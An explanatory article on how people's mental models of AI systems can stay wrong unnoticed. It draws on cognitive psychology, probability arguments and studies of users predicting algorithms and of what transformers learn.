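# How users' wrong expectations of AI systems go undetected

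## What a mental model of an AI system is, and how it can be wrong unnoticed

A mental model is the picture a person has of a system and uses to predict what it will do. Anyone who regularly uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a mental model of what it can read, which questions it handles well and when its answers need checking. Instructions, explanations and habits from other software contribute to this model, but much of it comes from seeing how the system responds to what the person enters. A model built this way can stay wrong through months of daily use. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, borrowed the concept from cognitive psychology, and the older work already describes much of this problem.

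### From Craik to calculators

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to predict events, so that a person can choose an action by its likely result. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) explains that Craik required such a model to have the same relations between input and output as the thing it simulates, but not to look like it. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others began an independent theory of how people understand what they hear and read. It has a stricter requirement, that a mental model be "iconic", meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to the structure of the situation.

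The difference between the two requirements matters for AI because a user normally sees only inputs and outputs. A mental model can meet Craik's requirement for everything the user has seen and still get the system's structure quite wrong.

Confidence doesn't show that a mental model is right, either. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe a family of "illusory" inferences that nearly everyone draws with great confidence. Suppose that one of two statements is true: Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is watching television. But the true statement may be the one about Mark, and the one about Jane can then be false because she is kneeling but not watching television. According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni, people's quick, intuitive models represent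 what holds in each possibility and leave out what does not.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman applied the concept to everyday machines. He distinguished the machine from two models of it. The conceptual model is the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher draws up, and the mental model is the one in the user's head. Norman had watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and found their understanding meagre and full of gaps. They forgot details, confused similar devices, and had only a very limited ability to "run" their models in their heads. In his view, a mental model usually isn't technically accurate and doesn't need to be. It has to be functional, and people keep modifying it until they get a workable result.

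Norman's calculator users show where that process can stop. One simple four-function calculator needed two presses of the CLEAR button to empty all its registers, while the more advanced calculators did not need clearing before a new problem. People cleared every machine several times anyway, and some told Norman that the extra presses might reach further registers. The habit took little effort and worked on every calculator, so they never had a reason to drop it. Some of them called similar habits superstitions, which suggests they partly knew that those habits were unnecessary.

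*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural ones, which cover how it works inside. Someone can use a computer for years with only a functional model and not know what to do when it fails to power on. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to AI writing assistants in an experiment with 48 people. Users often combine the two kinds of model, basing a functional rule ("paste in the report and ask for a summary") on a structural guess ("it reads what I paste"). The rule can work well for a long time even though the guess is false.

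### The system's side, and what counts as a mismatch

The internal model of an AI system is the set of representations and the decision process inside it that produce its outputs. This definition doesn't require the system to have a picture of the world like a person's, though the word "model" can lead people to imagine one. *Understanding Is a Process*, for example, treats a watch as a model of the earth's rotation, although the two look nothing alike.

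An office experiment shows how far the two can diverge in a working system. For *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) mounted displays outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each display showed, on a scale from red to green, an estimate of whether the manager could be interrupted. Staff had always judged this themselves by looking at whether the door was open, listening for talking, and considering who was inside and what the conversation was about. The system could not sense the door, the visitors or the topic. It used keyboard and mouse activity, the windows in use on the manager's computer, nearby wireless access points and sound. A learning program had combined these signals into features, some of which relied on small quirks in one manager's data and were hard even for the researchers to interpret. In cross-validated tests, the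 estimates still matched the managers' own reports between 93.8% and 98.2% of the time.

A calculator has a conceptual model in Norman's sense, because its manufacturer can write one down. A system that learns from data may have no such document. Kulesza and colleagues remark that even the designers and builders of intelligent systems can have considerable difficulty understanding how those systems work. A user who wants to check her mental model may therefore find no authoritative description to check it against.

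A mismatch is a difference between the mental model and the internal model that makes the user predict wrongly on some possible input. Let *p(x)* be what the user expects on input *x*, and *s(x)* what the system does. A mismatch exists if *p(x)* ≠ *s(x)* for at least one input the user could enter, even if she never enters it. Many AI systems word their answers differently each time, so the prediction is about some property of the output, such as whether a summary contains the report's main conclusion. A false simplification, such as imagining that a search engine leafs through an enormous book, is a mismatch only if it leads to a wrong prediction on some input.

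Mismatches are easy to confuse with system errors. If a user expects a chatbot to get a long multiplication wrong and it does, that is an error without a mismatch. A mismatch without an error can do more damage. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, describes a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files on the user's behalf. The programmer believes that the agent cannot read any file listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to leave out of its records. If that belief is wrong, sensitive data may go to an outside company even though the agent writes good code.

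Over-reliance is the behaviour of relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, while a mental model is a set of beliefs and expectations about the system. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats inappropriate reliance as a possible result of incorrect mental models, but either can occur without the other. A tired user may accept answers she knows are unreliable. One of Norman's subjects was unsure what the clear button would erase from memory and wrote her partial results on paper, so a wrong guess about the button could not have made her lose any work.

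A user can form a wrong mental model of an AI system without being deceived by it, even when every output is accurate. The system deceives the user only if its outputs cause a false belief, and do so because that belief serves a goal the system is pursuing.

### Three ways a mismatch escapes notice

In an invented example, an analyst at a charity gives an AI assistant long reports and asks for one-page summaries. She believes the assistant reads the whole of each report, but the software passes only the first ten pages to the assistant and drops the rest without notice. Nearly all the reports she receives state their conclusions at the start.

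For the first few months every summary is right. "It reads everything" and "it reads ten pages" lead to the same expectation for a report with its conclusions up front, so *p(x)* = *s(x)* for every report she has tried. This is accidental agreement, in which the user's wrong picture predicts the right output on every input met so far. She could check the conclusions in each summary against the original and find no errors, much as Norman's subjects could press CLEAR a fourth time and find the calculator clear. According to a theory by the human-factors researcher Neville Moray, which Tullio and colleagues summarise, expert users end up in a similar position. They settle on a reduced model that covers most of the behaviour they have observed, and treat several of the system's inputs as a single concept.

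Then a report arrives that opens with an encouraging interim finding and withdraws it on page 40. The summary presents the interim finding as the result. The analyst has not read the report, because the summary was meant to save her from reading it. The summary is clear and resembles all the earlier ones, so she counts it as another success. This is an unrecognised error, a wrong output that the user takes to be right. She has mistaken evidence against her picture of the system for evidence that supports it.

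In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. They argue that a user's ability to notice and name a breakdown in a conversation depends on the user's mental model of the system. Nobody can repair the breakdown until the user has done both. The analyst would have distrusted summaries of long reports if she had known about the ten-page limit, but she could discover the limit only by noticing a bad summary.

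Some weeks later, a colleague who has read another of the reports tells her that the summary left out the report's main recommendation. She checks and agrees. But the file was a poor scan and she had typed her request in a hurry, and either would explain the omission. She adds the recommendation by hand and carries on as before. This is a discounted error, which the user notices but blames on something other than her own mental model of the system. Her explanation is reasonable, because poor scans do cause such failures. Moray calls the more stubborn form "cognitive lockup", in which the user tries to fit the new behaviour into her existing model instead of rethinking the model. Long experience makes this harder to break because it has given her so much confidence.

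Tullio and colleagues saw something close to this in their human resources department. They followed eight members of staff for six weeks and planned five interviews over that time. By the end, the staff had given up many of their early misconceptions about what the system could sense. Their broader beliefs about how it reached its estimates hardly changed, even when those beliefs were flawed and the staff had seen evidence against them. For one of the two groups, the display had shown up to three of the features behind each estimate, and the researchers concluded that such simple feedback may not be enough to speed up learning about what the system senses. The study shows that people can correct details of a mental model while keeping its basic structure, though eight people are too few to tell how common this is.

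A user's existing beliefs also affect how she interprets an odd output. Ammari and colleagues cite work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) on nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. People with a computer-science background or extensive experience with language models treated such an answer as an error and continued, while novices saw it as an autonomous act of the model and found it uncanny. Dismissing a fault is sensible when it is a one-off, but a fault that isn't a one-off can look the same to the user who dismisses it.

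The analyst would need different evidence at each stage. While the agreement lasts, checking her usual reports more closely achieves little, and she needs to try a different kind of report. For the summary of the withdrawn finding, she needs to check page 40 independently. After her colleague's complaint, she already knows the fact but needs a test that separates the possible causes. That test would use a carefully worded request and a clean copy of a long report whose conclusion appears only on the last page.

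### How researchers find out what users believe

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Norman insisted on separating the model a person has from the researcher's conception of it, and held that only observation and experiment with actual users could connect the two. Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families. The first is interviews and open-ended questionnaires, which the researcher leads. The second is think-aloud and teach-back sessions, in which the participant leads by talking through a task or explaining the system to someone else. The third is structured judgments, which include comprehension scales and tests in which people predict what the system will do. The fourth asks people to make something, such as a drawing of the system or a sorted set of cards. Researchers also combine these methods, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) mentions studies that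 asked people probing questions while they searched the web.

Kulesza and colleagues' test for users of a music recommender is a good example of a structured judgment. Each of its six questions described a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions. The 62 participants chose the action they thought would work best and stated how many of the options they could rule out. A right answer counted +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4, so totals ranged from −24 to +24. The scale separates people who are guessing, who score near zero, from people who are sure and wrong, who score near −24. Participants took the test before and after five days of using the recommender as they pleased. Half had received an explanation of how it worked and half only basic instructions, but neither group's average score changed significantly.

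An interview might have given a different picture of these people. Interviews capture what a person can put into words, and Tullio and colleagues cite a study by Borgman whose subjects found it easier to describe how to do a task than to describe the system itself. A drawing shows what parts and connections a person thinks the system has, but it contains no prediction to mark right or wrong. A prediction test gives a score but may not show the reasons behind it.

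*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI systems. Some of the studies evaluate how well users understand a particular system, while others explore what lay people think about a whole class of systems. Many of the mental models they elicit are neither functional nor structural, because people also reason about AI by analogy or as if it were a person. Sanchez and colleagues found that the choice of method depends more on the type of system and the customs of each research community than on theory, particularly in work on explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. They also found that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory" and "sensemaking". Two studies of users' mental models of AI may therefore have measured different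 things, and a disagreement between them may be due to their methods.

A mismatch consists of wrong predictions, so a prediction test comes closest to measuring one, but the result depends heavily on which cases the test includes. The analyst would get full marks on a test made up of reports like her own. Only a report with its conclusion on the last page would reveal her error, and to include one, a researcher must already suspect where the system differs from the analyst's mental model. A researcher can find the ten-page limit by looking briefly at the software. Finding such differences is much harder with the generative and agentic systems that Sanchez and colleagues have in mind, which are opaque, adapt over time and act for their users across files, applications and the web.

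## Why a wrong mental model can fit everything a user has seen

The analyst's early summaries were equally consistent with the assistant reading whole reports and with it reading only ten pages. Anyone who learns about a system from its outputs, including researchers, has this problem because many different processes can produce the same limited set of outputs.

### Many processes can give the same outputs

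A user has tried only some of the possible inputs, so her mental model can match every output she has seen and still be wrong about the rest. Suppose an AI tool summarises 20 kinds of report, and its summaries of each kind either include the main conclusion or don't. For an analyst who has tried 12 kinds, the other eight could come out in 2⁸ = 256 ways, all consistent with what she has seen. Most of these patterns are implausible and will never occur to her. Which one she adopts depends on her habits with other software and on her human generalisation function, the rule by which people use a system's answer to one question to revise their beliefs about how it will do on another.

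A long run of correct outputs can even come from a process that has no information about the task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the grid is full, and a move is legal if the chosen column has room. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Until a column fills up, an observer who checks only whether moves are legal can't tell that the program isn't tracking the board.

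More observation helps only if it includes an input on which the candidates differ. In a smaller example of the same game, two positions have the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal from only one of them has four moves, yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both. Someone could play any of those 29-move sequences without learning which position the game started from, even though the right four-move sequence would distinguish the two.

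### What a correct prediction is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the exact weight of an observation. Let *A* be the hypothesis that the assistant reads the whole report, *B* the hypothesis that it reads ten pages, and *E* the arrival of a good summary. Then

P(*A*|*E*) / P(*B*|*E*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*) × P(*E*|*A*) / P(*E*|*B*).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a report with its conclusions at the start, a good summary is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. This holds even if a good summary isn't certain. If poor scans spoil 3% of summaries under either hypothesis, the ratio is 0.97/0.97, which is also 1. Even after a hundred such reports, the odds should be the same as before the first.

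A user who considers only one hypothesis can still grow more confident with every success without making a mistake in her reasoning, because good summaries are evidence against a third possibility, *C*, that the assistant is unreliable and gets only half of such summaries right. In an example with invented numbers, the analyst starts out giving 60% to *A*, 30% to *B* and 10% to *C*, and *A* and *B* both guarantee a good summary of her usual reports. After ten good summaries, *C* is close to zero, *A* is at 67% and *B* is at 33%. Further reports of the same kind will barely change these probabilities.

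Now suppose the ten-page limit has never occurred to her. She divides her belief between only *A* and *C*, in the same proportions as before, which puts *A* at 86%. After ten good summaries, *A* reaches 99.98%. She has learned that the assistant works well on her reports, but she has treated all of this as evidence for her account of how it reads them. Her mistake resembles the illusory inferences that Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe, in which people feel sure of a conclusion because they have left something out of the possibilities they considered.

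The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer or whom he couldn't see, and Hans usually failed. Pfungst found that questioners made tiny involuntary movements when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. At nearly every earlier performance, the questioner had been visible and had known the answer, so Hans would have tapped the same number whether he was calculating or watching the questioner. His many correct answers were therefore no reason to believe he was calculating rather than watching.

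### Fifty uses without a noticed failure

The analyst's early reports never triggered the fault. Other users do trigger faults now and then, and they too can go a long time without noticing one. Let *p* be the share of uses in which the system fails, *d* the chance that the user recognises a failure when it happens, and *n* the number of uses. If the uses are independent, each passes without a recognised failure with probability 1 − *pd*, and the chance that all of them do is

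(1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

If a system fails in 2% of uses, a user who would recognise every failure has a 36% chance of noticing none in 50 uses. If she would recognise only 30% of failures, her chance of noticing none is 74%.

| Share of failures the user recognises | 50 uses | 150 uses | 500 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

*Chance of noticing no failure at all when the system fails in 2% of uses.*

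At one use per working day, 50 uses take ten weeks. A user who recognises 30% of failures would need 498 uses, or about two years at that rate, for a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

The same formula gives a limit on how bad a system with a clean record could be. If the user would have recognised every failure and has seen none in 50 uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6%. At any higher rate, the chance of 50 uses without a failure would have been less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of uses gives nearly the same bound. But the record limits only the product *pd*. For a user who recognises 30% of failures, the same 50 uses are compatible with a failure rate of about 19%. She will seldom know her own *d*, because she hasn't counted the failures she missed.

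All of this assumes that each use has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, but errors often cluster in particular kinds of input. Suppose that 2% of the reports customers send to the assistant have their conclusions at the back, and that it fails on all of these and no others. An analyst whose charity never writes such reports will see no failures, whether she uses the assistant 50 times or 5,000. Her 6% bound applies only to reports like those she has sent.

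Asking other users may not help either. If 10% of users meet a failure rate of 20% and the rest meet none, the average is still 2%. After 50 uses, about 90% of users will have seen no failures, even if they all recognise every failure they meet. If failures were spread evenly, that figure would be 36%. Most of the people the analyst could ask would therefore honestly confirm her experience.

### An experiment with hidden algorithms

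*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested how well people can learn to predict a system from its outputs alone. Each of 1,250 people in the United States saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and didn't know which one. The first screen showed six posts that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low, and people could load more. Participants then answered ten practice questions about which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and were told after each one whether they were right. They then answered thirty test questions without feedback. Random guessing would get about half of these right.

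Some of the algorithms simply counted likes or first-person pronouns, while others used large language models or a toxicity detector from real content moderation. Popowski and colleagues predicted that people could anticipate an algorithm only if its concept was available, compact and aligned. A concept is available if it comes readily to mind when someone looks at the feed, compact if people can hold it as a single idea, and aligned if the algorithm applies it much as a person would. Ranking by likes meets all three conditions. Ranking by commas is compact and aligned, but hardly anyone thinks of it. A formula that subtracts twenty times the retweets from the likes and divides by the views isn't compact, and a ranking by likes with random errors mixed in isn't aligned.

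People predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 54% for the other twenty. The lowest accuracy for any of the five was 79.6%, and the highest for any of the others was 61.6%. The algorithms' computational complexity had little effect on accuracy. For example, people did well at predicting a language model's ranking by writing quality but hardly better than chance at predicting a count of first-person pronouns.

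Participants also explained in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 (no match with the real algorithm) to 3 (a complete match). People with a complete match were right 97.5% of the time. Those whose explanation was completely wrong averaged 55%, so most wrong mental models did lead to errors in this experiment. Only 133 people had a strong or complete match, and all but eight of them had seen one of the five predictable algorithms.

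Even so, 8% of participants answered at least 80% of the questions correctly, although their explanations matched the algorithm little or not at all. Luck explains almost none of this, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 people guessing at random would get at least 24 of 30 questions right.

Correlations between features of the posts explain much more of it. Popowski and colleagues measured how often two different algorithms would order the same pairs of posts the same way. Ranking by replies, retweets or views agreed with ranking by likes on every pair, so a participant who thought retweets decided the order when likes did could have answered every question correctly. Ranking by lack of toxicity agreed with ranking by writing quality on 85% of pairs. Someone who perfectly applied one of these rules when the other was correct would have about a one-in-five chance (0.85¹⁰) of answering all ten practice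 questions correctly. Some of the correlations were accidents of the sample. One woman whose algorithm used likes, retweets and views scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words on top. Two people got near-perfect scores by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

The best evidence that these people predicted well because of the posts they saw comes from an earlier round of the research. Participants had done unexpectedly well at predicting the output of an algorithm that ranked posts by their ratio of likes to views, although many of their explanations had nothing to do with that ratio. Popowski and colleagues simulated the wrong theories participants described and found that these could account for the scores. They then ran another experiment with the same algorithm but chose posts for which the wrong theories no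 longer happened to match its ranking, and accuracy fell.

Participants' explanations show that they tended to start with whatever was prominent on the screen. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still believed it used likes, replies or similar counts. About half of all participants named a single feature. More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after getting a practice question wrong. One began with the time of posting, got a few answers wrong, and ended with time plus replies, retweets and likes.

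People who patched their theories this way rarely said how the features combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove because some combination of the features would probably fit any ranking. Popowski and colleagues believe that this leads to overconfidence. Feedback could even lead someone away from the truth. One participant first thought that the feed put news above opinion, but later gave up the idea. The concept was right, but the researchers had added random errors to that ranking.

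The study's design can make wrong theories look more accurate than they are. Each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, where correlated features are most likely to agree. When two posts differ only slightly in likes, the one with more likes may well have fewer replies. But participants were also told whether each of their ten practice answers was right, which gave them a chance to notice a wrong theory. People who use an AI system at work seldom get that feedback. The session took about 20 minutes, so it can't show what happens to a theory over months of use.

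### The same gap inside AI systems

An AI system also learns from a limited set of examples, and good outputs don't establish what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks, and neither received a map. Each learned to predict the next direction from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. For new pairs of origin and destination, the transformers gave valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

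The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's direction with a random legal one. The shortest-path transformer gave valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn would put a detour in only about a third of journeys. About a third of journeys failed at that setting, so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes it affected. A user who had only followed its directions without detours would have had no warning of this.

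The transformer trained on random walks did far better, giving valid routes 74% of the time even when there was a 75% chance of a detour at every turn. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, it looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers. As a check, the researchers also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the transformer's error rate, and that map was much more sensible. They concluded that the transformer's internal map was incoherent.

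Later work has overturned that conclusion for this transformer. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell from this activity whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the internal signal for the taxi's position to indicate a different intersection, the transformer chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

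According to Beckmann and colleagues, the transformer sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, and on unusual journeys the signal for the true position can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. The signal dropped most sharply when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Such situations make up 0.1% of those on journeys like the training data and 5.4% of those in the test behind the strange map. The transformer's errors therefore cluster in situations that would hardly ever arise in ordinary use.

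Beckmann and colleagues write that "a model's behavior underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it". A system can produce the same odd routes because its map is bad or because it loses its place on a good one. Vafa and colleagues had ruled out random slips, but they could not rule out the second explanation from the routes alone. That explanation fits the shortest-path transformer less well. Beckmann and colleagues found usable representations of only 12.7% of its intersections, and it never succeeded in their hardest detour test.

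Planetary orbits are a clear example because two theories predict them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in solar systems it had not been trained on with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. Five samples produced five different formulas. The same search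 recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that could already choose legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal next moves as the real one. They relate their work to the Rashomon effect in statistics, in which many different models predict equally well on the same task.

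Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to the form of the data. The earlier transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. How their transformers predicted orbits then depended on how many past positions they could use. Those with a long history fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, while those with only the most recent positions formed representations of the forces. Both methods can give the same next position on an undisturbed orbit, but if a passing star knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the old path would give the wrong position.

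These transformers are small by current standards and each learned a single narrow domain, so their failure rates don't carry over to today's assistants. None of the studies involved users, so the claim that a person would form a wrong mental model from directions that are valid 99% of the time is a modest inference from the two kinds of evidence together.

### Whether a mental model has to match the machinery

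Arguably, none of this matters to users, who need predictions rather than an accurate account of the machinery. Norman asked only that a mental model be functional. Popowski and colleagues agree, pointing out that people predict much of what gravity does without fully understanding general relativity, and can predict how an image classifier will sort cats from dogs without knowing how it works. Their experiment supports this view, since participants did well with algorithms whose workings none of them could have described.

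The objection is correct about resemblance, because a false picture is a mismatch only if it leads to a wrong prediction. But those predictions include ones about inputs the user hasn't tried yet. Popowski and colleagues themselves require a mental model to let the user work out what would happen if she entered something else. The woman who ranked posts by word count scored well, but her rule would probably have failed on a different selection of posts. Her score depended on a fact about the sample that she didn't know and had no reason to check.

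Some users never go beyond the range of inputs they have tried, and for them a wrong mental model may mean only a few extra presses of the CLEAR button. But it is hard to know where that range ends, because the boundary depends on how the system works internally. In the analyst's mental model, a nine-page report and a 40-page report with a late conclusion are the same kind of input, so she can cross the boundary without changing how she works.

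How much this matters also depends on what the user is trying to do. In an example from Popowski and colleagues, someone who browses social media for entertainment can get by believing that the algorithm puts popular posts first and inappropriate ones lower down. Someone who posts about past self-harm, hoping to reach others in recovery, may need to know exactly what the algorithm treats as inappropriate. Popowski and colleagues add that people often need to understand a system's internals to detect its errors, but their experiment didn't test this claim.

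However, work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, cited by Popowski and colleagues, found that showing people how a model worked could make it harder for them to predict what it would do. The analyst could work out which reports to test and which of her old summaries to check again from one fact about the system's structure, the page limit. She doesn't need to know how a language model represents a sentence.

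## How people generalise from a few answers to tasks they have not tried

After a few good summaries, the charity analyst might ask her assistant to check the figures in a report's budget or draft a reply to the report's author. She has never seen it do either, so she has to guess from the summaries whether it can. Her results depend partly on what the assistant can do and partly on whether the summaries have led her to choose tasks that suit it.

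Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people generalise using what they call the human generalisation function. The function, *b*(*x*|*x*′, *f*), gives a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, *x*′. Her belief beforehand is *b*(*x*|*f*), and the difference between the two is what she has inferred from that one answer.

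### Scoring a model on the questions people give it

Developers usually test a language model on a fixed set of questions. A user chooses her own, and she tends to choose ones she expects the model to get right. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's human-deployed performance as

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

added up over all questions *x*. Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, so all the shares add up to 1. The sum is the proportion of right answers among the questions she actually asks.

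An ordinary benchmark score has the same form, but its shares don't vary by model. In *h*(*x*|*f*), the shares depend on the model because people form an impression of it and choose their questions accordingly. A more capable model can score higher because it answers more questions correctly, or lower because it leads people to ask questions it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one can do arithmetic and nothing else. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose the weaker model's user works out that it is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else. It scores 1. The stronger model's user sees it solve a problem in multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do mathematics in general, and divides her questions equally among the three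 topics. It scores

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3,

although there is no question on which it does worse than its rival.

A reversal like this is possible whenever the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which people ask the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. It does not show how often real users come close to this.

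The score is also a proportion, so it leaves out the questions users don't ask the model. With 100 questions on each topic, the stronger model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The weaker model gives 100 right answers, and its user has to handle the other 200 questions herself. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, the user of the stronger model is better off. In medicine or law, a wrong answer may do far more harm, and then the stronger model's lower score matters.

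### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalise from one answer to other questions. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed large language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing tasks meant to be hard for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, 492 of which combine the responses of at least eight people.

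Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's minds. For example, people don't think that knowing about a television sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those in later rounds. The final version predicted this with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular, and they depend on what the questions are about.

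Vafa and colleagues then applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 0.46 chance that a belief would change if the model had got the first question wrong, and a 0.32 chance if it had got it right. These figures don't measure the size of the change. The perceived difficulty of the questions seemed to matter too. In one pair, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained a revised estimate by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

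People may have learned to generalise this way from experience with other people, and it seems to work better on them. In a smaller survey about high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, respondents judged answers without knowing whether they came from a person or a language model. Their estimates matched later performance more closely when the answers came from people. Respondents' confidence was less clearly related to actual success when they were judging a language model.

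Some of the failures involved questions that looked almost identical. Llama-2 (70B), a model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it would answer a second question of the same kind correctly. It got that question wrong, although little had changed except the players' positions.

Knowing the subject may not help a user much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the variation. It concludes that the only way to know whether a model suits a task is to test it on that task. For example, an analyst who checked how accurately an assistant predicted which donors would give again would learn little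 about how accurately it could predict the amounts.

### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues went on to compare eight language models with what people would expect of them. For each pair of questions, BERT estimated a person's belief *b* that the model would get the second question right, and *y* recorded whether it did (1) or didn't (0). The score for the pair was

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

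This score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight *α* sets how much wrong answers count, which corresponds to how sure a person must be before using the model. Someone who loses *α* from a wrong answer and gains 1 from a right one should use the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

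| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

*Match between people's estimated expectations and the performance of four of the eight models. Higher is better.*

OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first and Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked last at the 50% threshold, but at 99% Alpaca ranked first and GPT-4 last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

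The evidence for this is weaker than the reversal suggests. At 99%, all eight models scored within 0.013 of one another, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. A second scoring method also ranked it last at 99%, but first at 95%.

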